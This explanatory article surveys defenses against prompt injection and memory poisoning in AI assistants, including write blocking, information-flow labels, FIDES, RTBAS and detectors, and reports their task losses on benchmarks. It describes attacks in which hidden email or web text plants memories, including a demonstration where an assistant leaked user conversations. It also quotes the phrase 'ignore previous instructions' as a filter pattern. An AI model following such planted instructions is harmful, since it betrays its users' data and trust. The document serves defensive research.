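# What AI assistants lose when they cannot save memories after reading untrusted content

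## What does the rule block, and what can be lost?

Long-term memory is information that an AI assistant stores in one session (a single conversation) and can use in later ones. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have it. It saves people from repeating themselves, but outsiders can exploit it. Hidden instructions in an email or a web page can lead the assistant to store a false or harmful memory, which then affects conversations weeks later. A simple defense is write blocking, in which the system saves nothing more from a session to long-term memory once the assistant has read text that an outsider could have written. In tests this stops nearly all attacks of this type, but it also loses anything from that session that the user wanted kept and the system had not yet saved.

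### How assistants write and use memories

Either the user or the system can start a memory write, the act of saving something to long-term memory. ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, depended mostly on the user. It wrote only during the conversation and needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) reports that since April 2025 a background process has composed memories from users' past chats without any request, and that OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory around that process in 2026.

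Anthropic's older memory system summarised a user's chats every 24 hours, according to its *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (2026) introduced a newer system that saves topics during the chat, so a user who mentions that a deadline has moved to September does not have to add "remember this". Gemini users can ask for a memory in a chat or type one into the settings, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. A separate Gemini setting, which is on by default, automatically picks up key details from past chats.

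An automatic write needs an extraction step, in which software (often a second language model) decides what to keep from the conversation. The details depend on the memory backend, the mechanism that stores and retrieves memories. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, tested attacks on a simulated email assistant with four of them:

- An explicit list. The assistant calls a tool to add an entry when the user says something like "remember" or "save", and the system puts the whole list into the assistant's standing instructions at every turn.
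- Mem0, an open-source memory framework. A second language model extracts short facts from each turn and reconciles them with older facts. On later turns the system retrieves the ten most relevant.
- A searchable index of past conversations. The system cuts the conversation record into chunks of 512 characters and fetches the eight that best match the user's current message.
- A sliding window. There is no separate store; the system keeps as much recent conversation as fits into the model's input and cuts the oldest part.

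A memory affects an answer by being added to the model's input beforehand, whichever backend stores it. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for help with a work trip to Singapore. ChatGPT remembers from earlier travel planning that the user likes wildlife photography and quiet dinners and wants a hotel with strong air conditioning. It fits the itinerary to those preferences, though the new request mentions none of them.

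### Why a planted memory outlasts the session

Untrusted content is text that an outsider could have written or altered, such as an incoming email, a web page or a shared document. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that content, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares this to phishing, except that the attacker tricks the assistant instead of a person.

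The weakness arises because a language model predicts what comes next from a single run of text, with no built-in boundary between instructions and documents. A database, by contrast, can keep commands strictly apart from the data they operate on. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate the problem and should design systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed.

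An injection into an assistant without memory has to do its damage before the conversation ends. Microsoft has pointed out that memory lets an attacker plant something that acts later, when the original context is gone and the user is less alert. Das and colleagues note that a stored memory usually returns as part of the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's input, which developers train models to trust more than the text of an email. Defenses that inspect incoming emails and web pages do not examine the planted text once it is there.

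In *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025), researchers at Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describe a travel assistant they built on Amazon's Bedrock platform. They had it read a web page with hidden instructions, and its automatic end-of-session summary saved those instructions to memory. In later sessions, the assistant sent the user's conversations to an outside server. The demonstration ran with the platform's optional safeguards switched off, and Amazon told Unit 42 that those safeguards deal with the risk effectively.

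### The rule, step by step

Das and colleagues call their version of write blocking "no-untrusted-write". It needs one flag per session and a list of the tools that can return untrusted content.

1. When a session starts, the flag is clear.
2. When the assistant calls a tool on the list, for example to read the inbox, the system sets the flag.
3. When the assistant or the extraction step tries to write a memory, the system checks the flag. If the flag is clear, it stores the memory. If the flag is set, it drops the memory.
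4. The flag stays set until the session ends.

In an exposed session, meaning one with the flag set, the assistant can still read old memories, and anything it saved before the exposure stays saved. The tool call sets the flag regardless of what the tool returns, so reading a harmless newsletter sets it just as reading a malicious email does.

No language model takes part in the decision, so clever wording in an email cannot change the outcome. David C recommends deterministic safeguards like this one. He also repeats a principle from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Since nobody would let a stranger edit the user's memories, an assistant should not edit them while reading a stranger's email.

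If the memory store is clean when a session starts, meaning that no outsider has influenced its contents, the rule keeps it clean. Until the assistant reads untrusted content, it sees only the developer's instructions, the user's messages and clean memories, so whatever it saves is also clean. After that it saves nothing, so the store is still clean when the next session starts, and the same reasoning applies again. In tests by Das and colleagues with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 80% and 100% of attacks succeeded without a defense, depending on the backend, and 5% or fewer succeeded under the rule. This reasoning implies that none should succeed under the rule, but the undefended assistant also had a 5% attack success rate with no memory store, so some of the remaining attacks may not have worked through memory.

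The induction holds only if the list of tools covers every route by which outside text comes in, and some routes do not involve a tool. A user can paste an email into the chat. A link can also open an assistant with a request already filled in, which the assistant receives as the user's own message. Microsoft security researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 attempts by 31 companies to use such links to get themselves remembered as trusted sources. Write blocking would drop the memory if the assistant opened the company's web page before saving, but a memory saved before the page was opened would stay.

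Timing matters for ordinary memories too. The four steps work well when the system writes memories at each turn, but in the Unit 42 demonstration, Bedrock wrote one summary when the session closed. A flag check at that point would discard the whole summary, including anything the user had said before the assistant opened the web page, unless the designer split the conversation at the point of exposure. A background process like ChatGPT's adds another difficulty because it works from many old chats at once, so the system would have to keep the flag with each chat and leave out the flagged ones. ChatGPT's memory can also draw on connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A strict version of the rule would block that source entirely, because an inbox is full of text that outsiders wrote.

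### Information-flow control and taint

Write blocking is a blunt application of an older idea in computer security. Information-flow control means labelling data by origin, carrying the labels through every step, and forbidding actions that the labels do not allow. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the approach to papers by Dorothy Denning in 1976 and by Andrei Sabelfeld and Andrew Myers in 2003. In its simplest form there are two labels, trusted and untrusted, and one rule for combining them:

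label(result) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2) ⊔ … ⊔ label(input *n*)

Taint is the label that marks data, or a whole session, as influenced by untrusted content. The join, written ⊔, returns the least trusted label among the inputs, so a summary of nine trusted documents and one untrusted email is untrusted.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise recent project emails and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward private mail to an attacker. The system labels that email untrusted without needing to recognise the attack. As long as the email is in the model's input, the system refuses consequential actions such as sending mail to an outside address.

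Write blocking forbids an exposed session from writing to memory. Das and colleagues also tested a policy that uses the same labels but lets an exposed session write, attaching a permanent taint label to the entry. This policy instead forbids tainted sessions from sending email, and any later session that retrieves the entry becomes tainted too.

It is hard to decide how far the taint spreads, because any word in a model's input can affect any word of its output, and nobody can reliably tell from the output which words did. A cautious system therefore taints everything the model produces after reading the email. This may include a lot of output that the email did not affect, a problem researchers call over-tainting. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes designs that reduce over-tainting by replacing untrusted data with variables that the system can track,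 and calls for principled ways to relax labels where that is safe. Write blocking does not try to reduce it and uses one flag for the whole session.

### One session, three kinds of loss

Suppose a user asks the assistant to open a hotel's confirmation email. The assistant calls the tool that reads the inbox, and the system sets the flag. The email gives the dates of the stay. The user then says, "I always want a quiet room," and asks for a packing list, which the assistant writes. The rule stops the assistant from saving the dates, the room preference, or the packing list to long-term memory, though it could have saved all three without write blocking.

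| Kind of loss | In this session | Who produced it | Where else the user can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts taken from the untrusted content | The booking dates | Whoever wrote the email | The inbox |
| Facts the user stated after exposure | The wish for a quiet room | The user | The transcript of the chat |
| The assistant's own output | The packing list | The assistant | The transcript of the chat |

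Only the dates come from an untrusted source. They are also the easiest of the three to replace, because the assistant can reopen the email when the user next asks about the trip, although that exposes the later session to untrusted content too.

The room preference has no such backup outside the conversation. "Always" suggests that the user means it for every future booking, and it would be just as useful a year later, when the confirmation email no longer matters. If the user had said the same sentence one minute earlier, before the assistant opened the email, a system that writes at each turn could have saved it. The fact and its source would have been the same. The rule blocks the write because the assistant has opened the email, and it would do so even if the user had said "remember that I always want a quiet room". In the version that Das and colleagues tested, the write also fails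 silently, so the user may find out only when the assistant books a noisy room.

The assistant wrote the packing list, but probably with the dates and destination in its context, and a malicious email could have influenced what went into it. The user loses little if the list is generic, because the assistant can produce it again in seconds, but a list that the user corrected over several turns contains decisions that the assistant cannot reconstruct.

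The second loss is not clearly a mistake, because the stored memory may differ from what the user said. With an explicit list, the model composes the entry while the hotel's email is still in its input. If the user says "quiet room", a successful injection could make the model store something else and present it as the user's wish. Das and colleagues ran into this problem with another defense, which stores only what the user typed. They chose not to apply it to the explicit list, because an injected instruction could take over the tool call that writes the entry. They could apply it to Mem0 and the searchable index, where the software can pass the user's messages directly to the memory system and leave out the assistant's replies and the email.

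## How many tasks do information-flow defenses cost on AgentDojo?

Write blocking uses labels to restrict what an assistant remembers, and other defenses use the same labels to restrict actions such as sending an email or paying a bill. Researchers often measure how many tasks assistants can still complete under these defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. In one test, GPT-4o completed about 79 of the 97 tasks without a defense and about 50 with one. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, dropped from about 78 to about 60.

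### How the benchmark works

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments and filled them with invented emails, messages, files and accounts.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Example of a user task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, cloud drive) | 24 | 40 | Say how many appointments there are today |
| Slack (workplace chat, web pages, files) | 11 | 21 | Invite Dora, whose email address is on her website |
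| Travel (flights, hotels, restaurants, car rental) | 28 | 20 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 11 | 16 | Pay a bill saved as a text file |

The assistant receives one instruction and chooses its own tools, sometimes chaining as many as 18 calls. A short program then decides whether the task succeeded by checking the assistant's answer and comparing the environment before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the assistant might fool the judge too.

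Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the assistant completes when nobody is attacking. For the security tests, the benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment, which makes 629 pairs. Utility under attack is the share of those pairs in which the assistant completes the user's task and the attack has no side effects. A defense can raise this second score by preventing hijacks and lower it by refusing actions that the user needs, so benign utility is the better guide to what a defense costs on an ordinary day:

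cost = benign utility without the defense − benign utility with it

In the original 2024 tests, GPT-4o scored 69.0% on benign utility and 50.1% on utility under attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest benign utility, at 78.2%, and Llama 3 70B scored 34.5%. These models are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o scored higher in later work by other teams, so the utility lost to a defense is only meaningful relative to the undefended score from the same study.

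### FIDES, step by step

Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare several ways of enforcing the same labels. The designs differ in the planner, which decides what to do after each tool result. A basic planner passes every tool result straight to the model, so a single untrusted email blocks consequential tool calls for the rest of the conversation. Write blocking stops memory writes in much the same way.

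Their own design, FIDES (short for Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), keeps untrusted text away from the model that does the planning.

1. A tool returns a result, and the system labels each field in it. In an email, for example, the body has its own label.
2. If a field is less trusted than the conversation so far, the system stores the field under a variable name and shows the planning model only that name.
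3. The planning model can use the name in a later tool call. The system fills in the real contents just before it makes the call.
4. If the task needs a summary or a fact from the hidden text, the planning model sends a question to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, which also stays hidden.
5. If the planning model has to read the text before it can decide what to do, it can open the variable. The conversation is tainted from then on.
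6. Before each tool call, the system checks the labels against the policy for that tool and refuses the call if they do not match.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. A basic planner reads the emails and writes the message itself, so the decision to send comes from a tainted conversation. With FIDES, the quarantined model writes the summary, and the planning model sends it by name without seeing it. A malicious email could still spoil the summary, for instance by getting the quarantined model to leave it blank, but it could not add a recipient or trigger another tool call, because the planning model makes those choices and never reads the email.

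The policies vary by tool. Sending money, booking a hotel and changing a password require a trusted conversation. The assistant can send an email or direct message, or create a calendar event, in a tainted conversation if everyone who receives the information already has the right to read it and the text contains no untrusted link.

AgentDojo does not come with trust labels, so the team chose its own, labelling a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark uses it. Some attacks arrive in the body of an email, so every email body counts as untrusted, including those from the user's colleagues.

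### What FIDES and the basic planner lost

The table gives benign utility in percent, averaged over five runs. The last column converts the percentages into task counts, using the number of tasks in each environment.

| Model and defense | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Banking | Tasks out of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defense | 75.0 | 93.3 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 79 |
| GPT-4o, basic planner with policy checks | 37.0 | 20.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 40 |
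| GPT-4o, FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 47.6 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 50 |
| o1, no defense | 70.0 | 87.6 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 78 |
| o1, basic planner with policy checks | 48.0 | 17.1 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 44 |
| o1, FIDES with policy checks | 64.5 | 54.3 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 60 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, than a basic planner that also enforces the policies. Compared with an assistant that has no defense, FIDES's average task completion rate over the four environments is 34 percentage points lower with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with o1.

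By the team's own count, 152 injections succeeded against undefended GPT-4o and none succeeded once FIDES enforced the policies. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three successes against FIDES, all in Slack, but the team inspected them and did not consider them real injections. In one type of misjudged case, the benchmark counts an attack as successful as soon as the assistant requests a tool, even if the policy then refuses the request.

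Utility falls for two reasons. The planning model has to work with variable names in place of hidden text, which makes its job harder, and the policy checks refuse some calls. Running FIDES with the checks switched off separates the two effects. Hiding text reduced the number of tasks GPT-4o completed from about 79 to 59, and the checks reduced it by another 9. The stronger model, o1, lost only about 3 tasks to hidden text and 15 to the checks.

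Travel tasks are the exception to the general pattern. The basic planner lost none of them with GPT-4o, because many only need tools that the policies allow in a tainted conversation. FIDES did much worse with GPT-4o, which often mishandled the variables, but the gap was mostly gone with o1.

Costa and colleagues report no measurements of their system's running overhead. They say that each question to the quarantined model adds a turn, which takes time and tokens (the units of text by which providers charge). Their version asks questions and makes tool calls one at a time, and they expect batching to reduce this overhead.

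### Which tasks fail, and why

Whether a task can succeed under these rules depends mostly on whether its plan depends on untrusted data. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls, with one final response, works whatever the data turn out to be. In symbols, a task is data independent if

⋂ S(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *d* in *D*

Here *D* is the set of possible contents of the inbox, files and accounts, and S(*d*) is the set of action sequences that solve the task when the contents are *d*. If the intersection of S(*d*) over all *d* in *D* is not empty, at least one action sequence solves the task whatever the contents are, and the planner can choose it before reading anything.

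They sorted all 97 AgentDojo tasks by hand. Their percentages work out as follows:

| Type of task | Example | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Banking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, contents passed along unread | Forward three emails | 19 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 26 |
| Fixed plan, but a model must read the contents | Summarise three emails and send the summary | 19 | 8 | 18 | 6 | 51 |
| Plan depends on the contents | Create an event if an email asks for a meeting | 2 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 20 |

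With a perfect model, the version of FIDES in these tests should complete the first two types, or 77 of the 97 tasks. The other 20 require the planner to read untrusted text before it can choose which tool to call. In the banking environment, many tasks require the assistant to open a file and follow the instructions in it. Once the assistant opens the file, the policy blocks it from scheduling a payment or changing the user's details. The designers intended this, because the system cannot tell a genuine bill from one that an attacker has edited.

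The results with o1 fit this explanation fairly well. o1 completed about 18 fewer tasks with FIDES than without it. About 13 of those were in banking and Slack, which contain 16 of the 20 tasks whose plans depend on the data. In those two environments, o1 came within three points of the score that the team's classification predicts for a perfect model, so a better model would gain little there under the same rules. In workspace and travel, most of the gap to the predicted score is unrelated to the defense. Even without any defense, o1 completed only 70% of workspace tasks.

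Other failures come from model mistakes. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channel, but GPT-4o fetched a list of all channels anyway. Channel names count as untrusted in that environment, so the unnecessary call tainted the conversation and blocked the task. GPT-4o also mixed up variable names.

Some of the 20 tasks may be recoverable because FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer. In the meeting example, the planning model would receive only a yes or no on whether there is a request, and the date and names would stay in a variable that goes straight to the calendar tool. A yes or no carries too little information to hold an instruction, so a policy could reasonably let the planner act on it. The AgentDojo tests did not include this feature because most of the tasks do not need it. An attacker could still cause an unwanted event by writing an email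 that asks for one.

The scores also partly reflect luck. Costa and colleagues tested a stricter planner that can pass variables along but cannot read them or ask the quarantined model about them. None of the 20 travel tasks should be possible this way, yet GPT-4o completed 43% of them. It recommended hotels without seeing their ratings and sometimes guessed right. With o1, the same planner completed 2%, presumably because o1 guessed less. A planner can also pass a few tasks by doing nothing. In one, the user tells the assistant to pay a bill "like last month" when it lacks the details, and a planner that cannot read anything passes by giving up.

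In another banking task, the user wants a new password if any recent transaction looks suspicious. The transaction descriptions are hidden because they are untrusted, but the amounts are visible. GPT-4o treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password without opening a description. This broke no rule and the benchmark counted it as a success, even though the assistant ignored most of the evidence. Benign utility can therefore overstate how useful an assistant remains under a restrictive defense, especially when the model tends to guess.

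### RTBAS and CaMeL

FIDES hides untrusted text by default. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to identify which parts of the conversation matter at each step, and hides only the restricted parts that do not.

1. Before the model produces its next message, a screener marks the parts of the conversation that seem relevant to it.
2. The system joins the labels of those parts into a single label for the step.
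3. It blanks out everything in the conversation that is more restricted than that label.
4. The model chooses a tool call from what remains.
5. If the policy forbids that call under the step's label, the system asks the user to confirm it.
6. The tool's result inherits the label of the step as well as its own.

Step 3 keeps the method safe when the screener is wrong. If the screener overlooks a malicious email, the system blanks out the email, so the model cannot follow its instructions. Screening errors reduce utility instead, because marking too much causes unnecessary confirmation requests and marking too little hides text that the task needs.

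The team built two screeners. One has a language model read the conversation and list the relevant parts. The other uses a small open model to measure how strongly each part of the conversation influences the output, and a classifier turns those measurements into a decision. The classifier's training data came from 40 AgentDojo cases, so this screener may score better on AgentDojo than on unfamiliar tasks.

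With GPT-4o and no attack, RTBAS lowered utility by 10% with the language-model screener and by 7.4% with the classifier. In travel and workspace, it did 5% better on average than the undefended assistant, but in Slack, utility dropped to 22% with the language-model screener and 33% with the classifier. Many Slack tasks involve reading an untrusted website and then acting on it or posting a summary to a channel, which Zhong and colleagues consider inherently unsafe without the user's approval.

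RTBAS's losses are smaller than those of FIDES with the same model, but that does not make it the better design, because each team chose its own labels and policies. Whatever the mechanism, a system will block fewer actions if its policy treats more data as trusted. Labelling can also affect security. Zhong and colleagues describe a workspace case in which text labelled as the user's own contained a possible injection that the system did not track.

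The AgentDojo test also skipped every call for which RTBAS would have asked the user to confirm, so RTBAS would complete more tasks with a real user who said yes. In a separate set of 37 tasks involving private data, RTBAS with the language-model screener completed 40% if the user refused every request and 83% if the user approved every one. Confirmation requests therefore replace some failed tasks with interruptions, and Zhong and colleagues warn that people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading.

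RTBAS roughly doubles token use, running time and price. On the banking tasks, the undefended assistant used about 2,700 tokens, took 4.4 seconds and cost 1.5 cents per task. The classifier version used about 5,000 tokens, took 8.7 seconds and cost 2.8 cents. The version with the language-model screener used about 5,900 tokens, took 9.7 seconds and cost 3.2 cents. The classifier version is expensive because the main model runs twice, once to write a draft for the screener to analyse and once to produce the real output.

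CaMeL, which Debenedetti published with other co-authors in 2025, belongs to the same family. Costa and colleagues describe it as a planner that works in code and resembles programmer Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and a separate model without tools handles untrusted text. FIDES uses this pattern for its quarantined model. Because both designs keep the planner from acting on untrusted text, CaMeL probably has trouble with the same kind of task, where the right plan depends on that text.

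### How a detector loses tasks

A detector is a useful comparison with information-flow defenses because it tries to recognise malicious text and does not look at where the text came from. Debenedetti and colleagues tested GPT-4o with one such detector, a small classifier from the company ProtectAI that scans every tool result and aborts the task if it finds anything suspicious.

The detector cut the attack success rate to about 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that benign utility fell well below the undefended 69.0%. Under attack, the assistant completed 21.1% of the users' tasks with the detector and 50.0% without it. The drop under attack is only partly due to false alarms, because the detector also aborts the task when it catches a real injection.

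Two other simple defenses in the same tests increased benign utility. Repeating the user's instruction after every tool result raised GPT-4o's benign utility to 85.5%, probably because it kept the model's attention on the task, but 27.8% of attacks still succeeded. With the second defense, the model chose the tools it would need before it read anything untrusted, and 7.5% of attacks succeeded. This defense cannot help when the attack needs only tools that the user's task also needs, which was true in 17% of the test cases.

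False alarms depend on wording, so the same request may work with one email and fail with another, and the user can't predict which. Information-flow control is more predictable. If a policy forbids payments after the assistant opens an outside file, those payments always fail, and the user can learn to open the bill and enter the payment by hand. Information-flow control loses more tasks in some environments, but the designer can list most of these losses in advance.

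### Has the gap narrowed since?

GPT-4o completed about 29 fewer AgentDojo tasks with FIDES than without it, while o1 completed about 18 fewer. It is harder to tell whether this loss has continued to shrink, because researchers in 2026 have often used other tests or other defenses.

One reason is that AgentDojo's attacks are out of date. *APPA* (2026), which presents an information-flow defense that tries to recover after a refusal, omits the benchmark because frontier models resist its standard injections even without a defense. Frontier models are still vulnerable to other attacks, though. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a contest run by the security company Gray Swan in which attackers succeeded against all 13 frontier models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% over 272,000 attempts.

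The ordinary tasks may also have become easy. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) reports 100% benign utility across all four environments for both AgentDojo's built-in defense and its own method, which strengthens an application before it runs. Neither defense tracks labels the way FIDES does, so the result doesn't measure how many tasks are now lost to label tracking, but it suggests that lighter defenses no longer stop agents from completing these tasks.

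*APPA* also objects that the tasks are too short. The assistant typically reads something, acts on it and stops, so a refusal has no later steps to disrupt. In tests of several current models on two other benchmarks, no attacks succeeded against the recoverable defense. On one of them, AgentThreatBench, assistants using the defense completed between 64.2% and 76.7% of tasks, depending on the model and the prompt.

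On the other benchmark, Bench-Corp, utility depended heavily on what happens after a refusal. It fell to 35.0% when the researchers removed the part that offers the assistant a remedy, and to 56.5% when they kept the remedies but removed the assistant's ability to branch off a separate line of work. No attacks succeeded in either case, so the recovery steps added a lot of utility without a measured loss of security. Write blocking, in the form that Das and colleagues tested, has no recovery step.

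Defenses probably lose more tasks when the work is more open-ended. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses on five models and found that most either gave up considerable utility or were insecure. It also reports that earlier work on AgentDyn, a more open-ended successor to AgentDojo, found that fixed, closed tasks understate how often defenses block legitimate work.

Their analysis sorts tasks by how much the user specifies. Some requests give the action and all its details, others give the action but leave the details to a document, and some leave even the choice of action to the document. Ma and colleagues argue that real users mostly make the less specific requests, because the point of an assistant is to avoid spelling everything out. Requests that leave the action open are the ones where the plan depends on untrusted data, and they make up about a fifth of AgentDojo's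 tasks. If they are more common in real use, a defense like FIDES would stop assistants from completing a larger share of tasks than the benchmark suggests.

Better models therefore lose fewer tasks by mishandling hidden text, but they cannot remove refusals that follow from the policy itself. Reducing those refusals requires a design change, such as restricted yes-or-no answers or a way to recover after a refusal.

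### Blocked actions and lost memories

AgentDojo has no long-term memory. Debenedetti and colleagues note that it does not yet cover a user who gives the assistant several tasks over time without resetting its context. No user task or score depends on the assistant remembering something for a later session. An assistant with write blocking would therefore do exactly as well as one with no defense.

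The closest thing to a memory write in AgentDojo is saving text to a file in the cloud drive. Under Costa and colleagues' policies, a tainted conversation may not create a file but may add text to an existing one if everyone with access to the file is allowed to read that text and it contains no untrusted link. This would be a poor rule for memory because it mainly protects against leaks rather than planted instructions.

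The two kinds of loss also affect users differently. When FIDES blocks a tool call, it reports this to the planning model, which can try another route or explain the problem. The user finds out in the same session and can pay the bill by hand. By contrast, nothing in the current session depends on a dropped memory, so the task still succeeds and the score does not change.

The explanation for the failures does not fully apply to blocked memory writes either. Under FIDES, the tasks that fail by design are those where untrusted text determines the plan. Saving "I always want a quiet room" is not one of them, because the right action is the same whatever the hotel's email says. The task is data independent by the definition above, and a planner that had kept the email hidden could save the preference safely. Write blocking still prevents the save, just as the basic planner with policy checks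 refused many actions that did not need to depend on the untrusted text.

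## Why do some tests of memory defenses find almost no loss?

Several researchers report that defending an assistant's long-term memory causes little or no loss in ordinary use. Their benign tests did not require the assistant to save anything after reading untrusted content, so write blocking could still cause a large loss that these tests would miss. The most careful of these studies checked where each message came from, but its test conversations contained no messages from outsiders, so the check never blocked anything.

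### Four defenses on ordinary conversation

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured what an assistant loses under four memory defenses when nobody is attacking. The test material came from LoCoMo, a public set of ten long dialogues that each span many sessions and come with questions about their content. The assistant reads a dialogue one message at a time while Mem0 extracts memories from it. The assistant then answers each question using the ten stored memories that best match the question.

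To keep the cost down, Bhowmik used the first five dialogues and cut each one to its first 150 turns. The full dialogues run from 369 to 680 turns, so the cut removed some of the evidence for most of the 999 questions. Bhowmik kept the 266 questions that lost none, and a cap of 75 per dialogue reduced these to 255. For 55 of those, the right response is to decline, because nothing in the dialogue supports an answer. The accuracy figures below cover the other 200. Bhowmik ran every defense three times on each dialogue, always with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

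| Defense | What it does | What it blocked | Change in accuracy (points) | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitization | Blocks turns that match eight typical injection phrases | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.7 | 0% |
| Provenance check | Blocks turns that did not come from the user | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.8 | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | Asks the model whether a turn looks suspicious | 9 of 2,250 turns | +4.7 | 1.5% |
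| Reranker | Asks the model whether to trust each retrieved memory | 169 of 7,650 memories | +0.6 | 3.0% |
| All four together | | 9 turns and 101 memories | +4.7 | 4.5% |

The test detected no loss of accuracy from any defense. The 95% confidence intervals extend between 2.4 and 4.6 points on either side of the estimates, so the test could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. Bhowmik says explicitly that detecting no loss is not the same as there being none.

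### Why the provenance check never fired

Of the four defenses, the provenance check is most like write blocking, because both depend on the text's origin and not its wording. But LoCoMo doesn't record the origin of its turns, and Bhowmik's software treats a turn with no recorded origin as the user's, so the check let all 2,250 turns through. Bhowmik acknowledges this and uses the 0.8-point change to measure random variation between runs.

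Write blocking would also have blocked nothing here. The assistant never opens an inbox or a web page, so the session's flag would stay clear and the system would save everything. A rough formula shows how much depends on the choice of questions:

loss in accuracy ≈ *f* × (*a* − *b*)

Here *f* is the share of questions whose answers the rule keeps out of memory, *a* is the accuracy on those questions without the rule, and *b* is the accuracy with it. On LoCoMo *f* is zero, so the loss is zero however much the assistant depends on its memory. Even if the rule had affected a few questions, the test might not have detected the loss. The undefended assistant averaged about 62% over the five dialogues, so if 5% of the questions had depended on blocked memories and the assistant had failed all of them, overall accuracy would have dropped by about three points. That is within the margin of error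 for some of the defenses.

Even if LoCoMo had origin labels, the provenance check would still understate the loss from write blocking, because the check judges each turn separately. In the earlier hotel example, it would let the system save the wish for a quiet room, which write blocking discards.

The tests also contained little that would trigger the other defenses. Sanitization looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which people rarely use in everyday conversation. Emails and web pages may cause more false alarms. On AgentDojo, the detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tested cut the share of tasks GPT-4o completed without an attack present from 69.0% to 41.5%.

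### Missing memories, same accuracy

The reranker did block some memories, and its results show that accuracy can be a poor measure of missing memories. It has the model classify each of the ten retrieved memories separately as one to trust or drop. The model is not given the question or the message that the memory came from. Only 2.2% of the classified memories were dropped, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one. Accuracy still barely changed, at +0.6 points with an interval from −2.6 to +3.8.

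Nobody had planted anything in these dialogues, so every drop was a false alarm. An outside annotator examined a sample of 50 drops without knowing how they had affected the answers, and Bhowmik settled four unclear cases. The content of the memory gave some reason to drop it in only two cases. Another 26 drops removed a memory relevant to the question, but the undefended assistant answered correctly and the defended one failed in only three of those. In the rest, the other memories may have been enough, or the assistant may have got the question wrong either way.

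A test of write blocking could go wrong in the same way. The assistant might discard much of what a user said and keep its score because the questions were about something else. The damage would also last longer, because a blocked memory never reaches the store, whereas the reranker leaves the memory there, where a better filter could still use it.

Bhowmik recommends that researchers report how often a defense withholds memories, alongside accuracy, token use and attack success rate. This would be easy for write blocking, because the system checks the flag at every attempted write and could count the writes it drops.

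### A cost that came mostly from the model

In an earlier version of the study, Bhowmik attributed a 4.4-point loss in accuracy to the reranker. But in those runs, the defended assistant used GPT-4o mini to judge memories and answer questions, while the undefended assistant answered with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. To separate the two effects, Bhowmik later had GPT-4o mini answer from the undefended memory stores with no defense running. Changing the model alone lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, about two thirds of the original loss, and adding the reranker lowered it by another 1.5 points. Neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the estimated loss disappeared when the same model did everything.

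The memory store varies from run to run too. Sanitization and the provenance check blocked nothing, but accuracy on one dialogue was 6.1 points higher with sanitization and 9.1 points higher with the provenance check, because Mem0 had extracted somewhat different memories each time. The date also affects what Mem0 extracts, because Mem0 writes it into the instructions for its extraction model. Stores that Bhowmik built from the same dialogue on different days matched on at most 47 of 150 turns.

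Because of this variation, Bhowmik does not count the 4.7-point gain from anomaly detection as a benefit. The detector blocked one turn in each of three dialogues, but each blocked turn changed what Mem0 extracted from later turns. In one of those dialogues, only 31% of the answers still matched the undefended assistant's word for word. Write blocking would usually stop many more writes, so a test has to build each memory store several times to separate the effect of blocking from chance.

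A faulty memory system can also make a defense seem to cause little loss, because an assistant that saves few memories loses less when the defense blocks its writes. In an early setup with a larger Gemini model and a lower output limit, Mem0 stored 82 memories from one dialogue and 67 from another, and gave no error message. After Bhowmik changed the model and raised the limit, it stored 309 and 282.

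### Removing the tool that reads memories

In *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers*, Leong (2026) tested a defense called Memory Sandbox on nine open models. The defense removes the tool that retrieves stored memories, so the assistant can list the names of its memories but cannot read them. In the main experiment, it blocked every attack on eight of the nine models. In later tests, three other models got around it, partly by looking up the malicious document again.

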